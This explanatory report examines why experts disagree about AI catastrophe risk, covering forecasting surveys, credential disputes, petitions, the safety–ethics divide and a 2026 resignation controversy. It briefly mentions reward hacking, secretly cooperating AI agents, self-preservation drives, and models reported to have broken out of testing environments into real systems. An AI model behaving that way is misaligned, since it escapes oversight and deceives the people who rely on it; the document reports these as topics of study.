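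The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of people in the security survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep the American lead in AI. This figure combines an estimate with a value judgement, so someone who sees a 1% risk and would accept 0.5% counts the same as someone who sees a 40% risk and would accept 30%. The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

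### Whose forecasts have done better?

AI specialists have a better record than superforecasters at predicting AI progress. The tournament asked about three tests of language models and about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the specialists assigned a probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The specialists had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%.

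The participants with the best short-term scores disagreed about extinction. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their views on long-term risks. The specialists' better record on AI progress therefore doesn't show that their 3% estimate is closer to the truth than the superforecasters' 0.38%, but it does weaken any argument for a low estimate that depends on slow AI progress.

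Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups have since raised their ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040. On a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology as important as electricity, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. Both groups also forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed, assuming they ever did. The superforecasters now expect this slightly sooner than the experts do, with a median of 2047 against 2050.

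The panel may still be underestimating progress. In spring 2026 its members expected that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. A preview of one model reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. In the large surveys of AI researchers, the median date for AGI has also moved earlier, from 2061 to 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open whether the researchers had learned from recent progress or were continuing an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead.

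### Are sceptics less worried because they know less?

Safety researchers sometimes explain the disagreement by saying that other AI researchers haven't studied the problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, tested this explanation. It included a question about instrumental convergence, the idea that capable AI systems will tend to pursue subgoals such as self-preservation, whatever their main goals are. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. Another 21% knew it well or fairly well, a figure the abstract wrongly gives as the share who had heard of it. People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated.

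The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Learning about AI safety could make people worry, or worried people could be more likely to read about it. The correlation could also come from mixing two communities in one sample, since about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship that funded the survey, and they differed sharply from everyone else.

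Suppose 100 respondents work outside AI safety and 20 of them know the term. In both groups, those who know it and those who don't, 40% think the risks are overstated, and learning the term has changed nobody's mind. Adding ten safety researchers who all know the term and reject that opinion lowers the share among people who know it to 8 out of 30, or 27%, while the share among the rest stays at 32 out of 80, or 40%. A fairer test would compare only people outside AI safety with each other.

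Field's survey also included an experiment in which respondents read one of four passages chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Respondents' opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics simply haven't encountered the arguments, although people learn much less from a short passage than from a year of study. People can also know an idea without knowing its name, and about half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation.

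The most worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, so sceptics could likewise say that this worry comes from ignorance. The survey does support the narrower conclusion that many people who are good at building AI have not studied a central argument about its dangers, so their job alone doesn't qualify them to dismiss it.

### How people end up in each group

People's choice of job can by itself produce large differences in opinion between groups. In an invented group of 1,000 computer science graduates, 200 are worried about AI catastrophe. Of these, 80 go into AI safety and 40 join product teams. Of the 800 who are not worried, 16 go into AI safety and 400 join product teams. In a survey, 83% of the safety researchers would be worried, but only 9% of the product developers. This gap appears even though no one's job changed their views, and the share of all graduates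 who are worried is still 20%.

Some worried people join AI companies because they hope to make the technology safer, and people also learn from their work. Some safety researchers may have joined the field because they studied the arguments carefully and found them convincing, in which case their concern is some evidence of danger. To separate these effects, researchers would have to question the same people before they entered a field and again some years later.

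Recruitment for surveys can add to the imbalance. Nearly everyone in the Delphi study had spent at least two years working on AI risk. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed responded. One reader of the survey of safety leaders complained that the group was "heavily selected for belief alignment" and had received memos promoting some of the conclusions it then reached. An organiser agreed that the event had drawn people focused on existential risk, but thought the memos had mattered less. A sample made up only of product teams would be just as unrepresentative in the other direction.

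### What happened when opponents talked

Long discussions did little to bring the groups together, so unfamiliarity with each other's arguments probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed. The 2022 tournament put specialists and superforecasters into teams and offered prizes for accuracy and persuasion, but they failed to converge, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The institute later organised an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Months of structured discussion again produced little agreement, according to *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026).

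Koçak and colleagues looked for the sources of disagreement in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers. They used language models to break the guests' arguments into premises, then compared 7,477 pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk. Of the underlying disagreements, 40% were about what causes what, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. The guests on one podcast don't represent all experts, and people may leave their values unspoken, though the method tries to recover unstated premises. The adversarial collaboration pointed to the same sources of disagreement.

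The disagreement between LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy shows why talking has settled so little. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they predict different futures for AI, and even if they understand each other perfectly, the evidence may take years to arrive. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. He also thinks people's own AI assistants will block manipulation much as spam filters block junk mail, and that discoveries will spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy expects systems that rewrite themselves, and argues that nobody can keep such complex software free of errors for ever.

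These arguments also rely on knowledge from more than one profession. How fast discoveries spread depends partly on markets and secrecy, so an economist or a security specialist may judge it better than LeCun can. A committee could learn more by asking each group about the premises it knows than by asking all of them for a single probability.

### How far the choice of group moves the answer

The tournament gives the cleanest comparison, because both groups answered the same questions at the same time. The AI specialists' probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', and their probability of catastrophe was nearly six times as high. Changing the question affected the estimates almost as much. The specialists thought a catastrophe four times as likely as extinction, and in 2026 the median expert's estimate for 2100 rose fivefold when the institute specified rapid instead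 of slow progress. The safety leaders' 25% is about 66 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but the safety leaders answered a broader question four years later, so the choice of group explains only part of that difference.

Individuals within a group can differ even more. A reader of the safety leaders' survey calculated that the middle 90% of the tournament's estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%, excluding a few answers of exactly zero. An official who wanted a particular answer could find a well-qualified person to give it in almost any group.

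The choice of group hardly matters for cheap precautions such as safety tests and incident reports. Even a 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people, which would justify these measures if they reduced the risk even slightly. The choice matters much more for a long halt to AI development, which could cause deaths by delaying new medicines. A government that believed the superforecasters might reasonably reject a halt that it would accept if it believed the safety leaders.

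Superforecasters gave smaller disasters a higher probability than experts did, which reverses the usual order. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. They thought the likeliest causes were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, and an official would prepare for those in much the same way whichever group she believed.

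## How do the different camps in the AI debate use claims about qualifications?

People who argue about AI in public put a lot of effort into disputing whom to believe, mostly in four ways. They call an opponent unqualified, list eminent supporters, accuse the opponent of profiting from an opinion, or call the opinion an ideology. Every camp has both made and faced these claims.

### "Not a real AI researcher"

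Eliezer Yudkowsky never attended high school or university. Around 2000 he began writing about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. In March 2023 he argued in Time magazine that governments should shut down all large AI training runs, because otherwise everyone on Earth would most likely die. Critics often answer that he is self-taught, has never built a leading AI system and publishes mostly online.

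Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) applied a similar standard to papers when they reviewed academic writing about AI that escapes human control. They considered only peer-reviewed articles in two large databases, which they expected to be better argued than blogs and books. Their search in September 2024 found 233 items, and 81 remained after they removed duplicates and articles that did not fit. They found many bold claims with little support. Several articles tied the danger to machine consciousness, and one predicted that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its "own mortality".

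Peer review is a sensible filter because reviewers catch mistakes, but *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) points out that new safety research often appears first in preprints and blogs. There may therefore be better arguments than the weak ones in those 81 articles. Yudkowsky's argument, for instance, requires only a machine that is very good at pursuing a goal people don't share, and the machine need not be conscious.

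People with better credentials have also taken up some of Yudkowsky's concerns. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* traces the field of AI safety from Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom to a 2016 paper that set out five technical problems. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who co-wrote that paper, later co-founded Anthropic. One of the five problems is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) quotes Google's example of a robot that must remove visible dirt as fast as possible and hides it under the carpet. Researchers can test for reward hacking, so nobody has to rely on Yudkowsky's judgment about it, but no test has settled his forecast that everyone will probably die.

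AI ethics researchers face the same charge. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe opponents who dismiss ethics research as "non-technical" and irrelevant to humanity's long-term future. Roytburg and Miller report a more careful objection, that calls for justice or inclusion can be too vague for an engineer to build into a system. That is a fair complaint about some proposals, but not about the whole field. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed people's sex from photographs. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Running that test took technical skill, but deciding whether the police should use such systems takes knowledge of policing and a judgement about fairness.

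Researchers also disagree about which methods count. In a survey of 93 people who work on AI safety and ethics, *Studying People to Study AI* found that technical researchers tended to value research with human subjects less than other respondents did, and collaborated less across disciplines. Some technical researchers complained in interviews that their field reduces complicated harms to a single number. Finding out whether people are harmed by depending too much on a chatbot requires studying those people, which is outside the expertise of a researcher who has only tested software.

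Critics of AI sometimes look for a computer scientist to vouch for them. The writer Eryk Salvaggio gives himself as an example in Cybernetic Forests' *The Computer Science Fetish*. After he gave a talk at Berkeley, someone who claimed to work at the university's AI lab accused him online of using outdated language. Salvaggio checked his understanding, replied, and realised he was hoping for their approval. They were arguing about whether language models can express intent, and the other person answered that "one simply takes the intentional stance". The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Knowing how to build AI systems doesn't settle whether this is a good way to interpret them.

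Salvaggio adds that a "computer scientist" may specialise in compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine, and know little about language models. Critics who quote a computer scientist against the AI industry should therefore check what that person works on, as they would if the industry quoted one against them.

### Lists of eminent names

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists four leaders of Anthropic who signed, including Amodei and Olah.

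According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers wanted to create "common knowledge", which means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it too. A researcher who worries privately about extinction may keep quiet because she expects her colleagues to laugh. Once she sees that Hinton has signed, and knows that her colleagues have seen it too, she can raise the subject with less fear of ridicule. This is a good use of famous names, and it rebuts the claim that only eccentrics worry about extinction.

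A list of signatories is much worse at showing how common an opinion is. If 5% of the researchers in one field of 10,000 think AI could cause extinction, and 60% do in another field of the same size, an organiser who wants 300 signatures can find them in either field, since even the first has 500 people who agree. Readers see who signed, but not how many people refused or were never asked. The 2023 sentence also gave no probability and included no policy proposal, so someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 90% could both sign it, and company leaders could sign it and continue building AI.

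In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the next prominent list, in support of a much stronger demand. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, reports that Hinton and Bengio signed again, along with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the musician will.i.am, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), introduced Bannon and Beck as "leading media voices". The institute has since counted 134,015 signatures.

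The call sets two conditions, scientific agreement that superintelligence would be controllable and public support for it, and different people can help judge each. Hinton and Bengio can help judge the first. Prince Harry cannot, and the celebrities were easy to mock, like the film stars who testified to Congress about farming. But Harry's own note was about values, saying that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt wanted AI that cures diseases, and objected to AI that would "turn us all into slop junkies". Such remarks are relevant to whether the public wants superintelligence, though a duke and an actor are not a representative sample. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the argument had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds" and had now gone mainstream. Famous people can help an argument reach the mainstream, but their fame doesn't make it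 more likely to be true.

Mocking the celebrities also doesn't address the best-qualified signers' arguments. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the call as a demand for adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers say it might cause extinction. A better objection is that nobody has said how to tell when scientists agree, and the list of signers doesn't help decide whom to count. Consensus might come early if only people who build AI are counted, but if safety researchers are included, a determined minority could keep the ban in place for decades.

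On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety led a third list of signatures, for *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. They also said the company used "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, had weakened its safety pledges, and had lobbied for "self-serving regulation". They concluded that it was "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Three years earlier, the center had counted Amodei among the eminent people who took the risk of extinction seriously.

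The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls its signers "a rare coalition". They include Nate Soares, who runs the institute Yudkowsky founded; Guillaume Verdon, who started a movement to build AI as fast as possible; the psychologist Steven Pinker; and the AI ethicist Rumman Chowdhury. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Constantin in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

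They could still sign together because the text describes what Anthropic warns about without endorsing the warning. A signatory can call the company reckless if they believe the warning, or dishonest if they think it is nonsense. The word "safe" also helps. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) describes AI safety as a boundary object, an idea loose enough for several communities to share while each gives it a different meaning. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, used this looseness at a 2023 AI safety summit when she asked whether explicit deepfakes sent by an abusive partner are not "existential" for the woman they threaten. The 2026 list is therefore not evidence for or against a risk of extinction.

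Agreement among people from rival camps is better evidence about how Anthropic behaves, since they are unlikely to have copied one another. But most of the charges depend on documents that anyone can check. The center says that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its systems became too dangerous, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. A reader can compare the old policy with the new one and ask legislators what the company requested. The three signers who won the Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics, have no special skill at checking such charges, though the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe may have some. A few signers, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin of River AI, lead other AI companies, and Anthropic's defenders could say that these signers benefit when a competitor's reputation suffers.

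### "They profit from it"

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the best-known accusation of this kind. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that called AI a "real and mysterious creature" and said people were right to be afraid of it. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed the company for state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture is when companies get rules or regulators to serve their own interests.

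Such a strategy could work because following a rule often costs a small company as much as a large one. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $5 million a year. A company with revenue of $10 billion would pay 0.05% of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would pay half of its revenue. The large company could gain from the law despite paying the $5 million, because some of its rivals would close.

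A week later, Amodei pointed out that SB 53, the Californian transparency law that Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. The start-up in the example would therefore pay nothing, while a company just above the threshold would pay 1%. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups, but a weaker one to the charge that it wanted rules that suited it. De and colleagues quote an Anthropic document asking for regulation that is "as surgical as possible". A company can gain from light rules that it already follows, because they cost it little and may prevent heavier ones.

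The Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. That doesn't fit well with Sacks's account, since a company that wanted to burden its rivals would usually prefer stricter bills. Both could be right about different bills. To find out, someone would have to list what Anthropic asked for in each bill and estimate how much each request would have cost the company and its competitors.

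Others have said for years that fear helps sell AI. Salvaggio published "Fear of AI is Profitable" in April 2023. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, says that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. She thinks its policies focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on ordinary errors and misuse. So Anthropic's critics include an official who wanted fewer rules, an ethics researcher who wants attention to present harms, and campaigners who think the catastrophe is real. They agree that the company benefits from talking about danger, but that doesn't establish which of them is right about the danger.

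People's records are better evidence of whether their fear is sincere. Amodei co-wrote the 2016 paper on AI accidents five years before Anthropic existed, so he did not invent the worry to sell its products, though money may since have affected what he does about it. Elon Musk's record is less reassuring. A March 2023 letter asked companies to pause developing more powerful AI, and none of the major ones did. According to O'Brien, Musk was the letter's most prominent signer and was quietly founding an AI company at the same time.

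People who play down AI risk can also profit from doing so. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers are "paid to be doomers", and that readers should judge their statements accordingly. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, which would gain if governments ignored those people. Sacks was also a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in AI. By Andreessen's rule, readers should discount what both men say. A safety researcher paid by donors who fear extinction does have a reason to keep finding danger, but she would also lose her reputation if other researchers could not repeat her results.

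### "It is an ideology"

In 2024 Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published an influential argument that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) rests on an ideology they called TESCREAL. The name refers to seven movements, which Bareis and colleagues list as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good, and is a large funder of AI safety work. Longtermists give great weight to people who might live in the far future.

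Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, money and ideas, and have roots in twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. In their view, the hope that AGI will bring utopia and the fear that it will end humanity come from the same source, and both have led people to found and fund the companies trying to build it. They also argue that engineers can test whether a bridge or a drug is safe because it has a defined purpose, but that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because it has no such purpose. They therefore recommend building narrower systems.

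The engineering argument is the strongest part, and it doesn't depend on the history. A reader doesn't need to know about cosmism to ask how anyone would test a machine for every possible use, and many safety researchers ask this too.

The charge of ideology also matters where a conclusion depends on particular values. Suppose the future could contain ten quadrillion people, and a project would lower the chance of extinction by one in 100 million. A longtermist can say that the project saves 100 million lives on average, and so deserves money ahead of almost any programme that helps people now. Someone who doesn't count possible people this way has good reason to reject that conclusion. But people can worry about a 1% chance that AI kills everyone alive today without holding any unusual theory about the far future. The charge is therefore a serious reply to arguments from tiny probabilities,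 but a poor one to anyone who gives evidence that the probability is large.

Critics of the TESCREAL label say it groups together people who oppose each other. In a 2023 reply to earlier versions of the argument, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh compared the argument to a conspiracy theory and said it ignored the left-wing tradition within transhumanism. The label can cover Verdon, who wants to speed AI up, and Soares, who wants to stop it. People who share a history can still reach opposite conclusions, and an idea with an ugly origin can be true. Torres, listed as an "Anti-TESCREAL Activist", signed the 2026 statement against Anthropic along with Verdon and Soares.

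Gebru and Torres give outsiders a reason to ask whether safety researchers who agree with each other reached their conclusions independently, since many may have adopted the same philosophy before they studied AI. Opponents made a cruder version of this argument about EA in September 2026, during the dispute over Jacob Coxon's resignation.

Ethics researchers, too, are called ideologues. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that described "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a destructive ideology and required agencies to buy only language models that met its standard of neutrality. Officials can reasonably object to a model that distorts history to please its makers. But the gap that Buolamwini and Gebru measured between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men is a matter of fact, and someone who suspects their politics can check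 the result by repeating the test.

### How separate are AI safety and AI ethics?

These claims would do less damage if the people who exchange them worked together more. Roytburg and Miller measured how often they do. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model remove papers that didn't belong. Of the 6,442 papers left, about 45% used only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms, and 9.5% both.

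Roytburg and Miller then looked at who wrote papers together, leaving out authors with only one paper in the collection, and report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The figure would have been about half if researchers had chosen partners without regard to field, so the separation is large. But the paper's percentages are consistent only if the count leaves out everyone who had published on both subjects, and those people made up 51% of the 4,564 authors. The 83.1% therefore describes specialists, who mostly keep to their own side, while many of the other researchers had already crossed over at least once.

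Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the communities depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics specialists. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so this dependence comes mostly from the way a few prolific authors connect any research network, rather than from the safety–ethics split. Chains of five or fewer co-authorships linked only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random, which is a clearer sign of distance between the communities.

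AI ethics and AI safety researchers may work on the same problems even if they don't write together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 ethics papers from two conferences with 1,780 safety papers, most of them collected from laboratories and individual researchers. One of them read the title and abstract of each paper and labeled it with up to three kinds of risk. Some risks appeared almost entirely in one set of papers. Ethics researchers studied software that manages workers and decisions that people cannot appeal, while safety researchers studied AI that improves itself and AI agents that secretly cooperate.

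Seven kinds of risk appeared in both collections:

- AI systems whose workings nobody can explain
- wrong assumptions about what a system needs to do or can do
- unreliable tests and results that others can't reproduce
- weak governance
- secrecy about training data
- systems that fail when conditions change
- deliberate misuse

The two communities often approach these problems differently. When a test is unreliable, an ethics researcher may worry that it hides unfair treatment, while a safety researcher may worry that it hides a dangerous ability. Both would benefit from a better test, and they can help build one without accepting each other's views on extinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the language of the two collections has grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. They warn that this may partly reflect AI writing tools, which make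 prose more similar. Their categories depend on one person's reading of abstracts, so another reader might find more or less overlap.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which the AI safety and AI ethics communities deal with each other. Some people try to discredit the other side, including by ruling on who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics, and some refuse to discuss the disagreement. Others share a conference but hold separate sessions, and a few state their differences and work together on a common problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour this last approach, but they admit that confrontation can be useful when it exposes assumptions that would go unchallenged on a polite joint panel.

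Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community came to share its assumptions, looking at its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student might join a university group, read Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, take advice from people in the movement and end up at an AI company, still reading the same forums. Large donations helped the field grow, including some from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried in 2022, before his exchange went bankrupt later that year. De and colleagues build on this research and say it points to a risk of "epistemic monoculture", in which nearly everyone learns the same methods and worries about the same risks.

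This is good evidence that agreement inside AI safety is partly inherited, as it is among medical students who learn from the same textbooks. Ethics researchers also have their own conferences, funders and standard readings, but Ahmed and colleagues did not study AI ethics in the same depth. Their work therefore can't show whether agreement in AI ethics is any more independent.

### How companies claim authority

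AI companies also present themselves as qualified, and they have more money than either research community to spread that message. De and colleagues examined 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, collected by July 2025. These were the top 25 results from searching each company's website for words such as "harm", "trust" and "safety". The researchers read each document for what it covered and for how its wording made the company seem a legitimate authority.

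OpenAI based its authority on being close to the technology. It wrote that to deal with AGI's effects on society it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not be enough. This implies that people who don't build the most powerful systems can't guide them properly, which is also the assumption behind dismissing a critic as "not a real AI researcher". There is some truth in the argument, since a company that trains a model can run tests that outsiders can't. But outsiders lack access partly because the company withholds it, and the company could give independent testers the same model before release.

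The companies also pointed to committees and eminent people. OpenAI announced a safety committee that included its chief executive, Altman, and would consult former national security officials. Anthropic announced that Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, had joined the independent trust that helps it pursue its public mission. Readers can't tell from these people's names whether they can stop a release, who appointed them, or what happens when they disagree with the company, though they may know a great deal about security. De and colleagues found that, in the documents, the companies spread responsibility for safety among themselves, governments and users, but rarely made clear who would answer for actual harm.

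Google wrote that self-regulation, or regulation shared with government, had worked best in the vast majority of cases. But it also said that leaving decisions to companies "would be undemocratic" for uses of AI that could transform society. De and colleagues read this exception as a way to strengthen Google's authority over everything else. They may be right, but it is hard to see what Google could have written that they would not have read that way. A plainer reading is that Google conceded an important point. Officials can hold it to that concession by asking which uses it had in mind.

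The study has no comparison group, so it can't show that AI companies claim more authority than drug companies, universities or campaigners do. De and colleagues also didn't test whether readers believe what the companies write.

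## What happened when an Anthropic researcher's resignation set off a national argument in September 2026?

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text. In seven posts, he wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

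Employees had left both companies with similar warnings before, but far fewer people noticed. This time the warning set off a national argument, much of it about whether Coxon was qualified to give it.

### From the posts to the bill

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied about 80 minutes after Coxon's first post. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he said Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. His estimate runs to 2036, a longer period than Coxon's warning, which covered the roughly four years left in this decade.

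In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) lists two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution".

The Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the posts' overnight audience at more than 100 million people. A week later the first post showed 169 million views, though X counts views rather than people. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, also over safety, had reached about 6 million. paddo attributes the difference to replies in which current staff at the companies confirmed what a departing colleague had said. That is plausible, but the audience was also readier to listen after OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that summer that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer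 systems without permission.

On 9 September Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that "the very people building this technology" admitted it could threaten humanity's future. He promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. His argument relied on the builders' inside knowledge and on the idea that they were speaking against their own interests. The word "admit" supports both, because people admit to facts they would rather hide. But Coxon and Hubinger were giving opinions about the future, and some of their colleagues had been giving similar ones for years, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

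On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown (ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety*, 2026). The next day, according to paddo, he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". They disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had written that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, but Amodei wrote in his essay that slowing down did not mean halting training or technical progress.

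Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented their bill on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

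The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. AI systems already beat people at many cognitive tasks, so officials would need experts to tell them when a system met either part of the definition. The bill would therefore make who counts as an expert a legal question.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Sanders used their support but also told the Associated Press that "it doesn't take a genius" to say the industry should slow down. His appeals to expertise and to common sense are compatible if employees report what the technology can do and the public decides how much risk to accept, but they conflict if the public has to accept a forecast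 of extinction because employees believe it.

### How people built up and attacked Coxon's standing

News organisations introduced Coxon as a witness from inside the industry. Fortune ran the Associated Press story under a headline about what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", although he had worked at two companies in those years, mostly at OpenAI. A profile, *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026), opened by comparing him to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran the laboratory that built the atomic bomb and later warned against the bomb's use. Coxon, however, was one researcher among many. The same profile quotes a former colleague, Will DePue, who had told the Wall Street Journal that Coxon was a "normal researcher".

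Critics focused on Coxon's time at Anthropic, the shortest part of his career. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, wrote that he had been there for "all of four months". Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, put it at about six weeks, or a few months at most. Osterhout (2026), in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, reproduces a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". paddo cites a report that Coxon joined in July. If that is right, he can't have been there for four months, and six weeks is close.

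The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, defended Coxon's record but rejected his forecast. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), published on 10 September after Coxon appeared on Cooper's television programme, Marcus points out that Coxon had spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI. He calls it absurd to describe Coxon as an entry-level employee.

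How much Coxon's six weeks at Anthropic matter depends on the claim. Six weeks is a short time to learn how the company makes decisions, so listeners had reason to want someone who had worked there longer to confirm what he said about it, as Hubinger did. His short tenure matters less for his account of the industry's attitudes, because he had also worked at OpenAI. It hardly matters for the forecast of extinction, because more time at Anthropic would not have given him practice at predicting that.

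Some opponents said Coxon was working for the Democratic Party. Marcus mentions a thread that made this claim "without real evidence". The conservative site Townhall told readers in the headline of Bolt's (2026) *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* that the matter was now much less simple. Sceptics did establish that the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and that three accounts concerned with AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes.

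The timing shows that Coxon planned his publicity. People who resign in protest often do, as do companies releasing a product. To show that he was a party operative, his critics would need evidence such as payments or instructions from the party. Even then, they would still have to explain why Hubinger, who kept his job at Anthropic, agreed with him.

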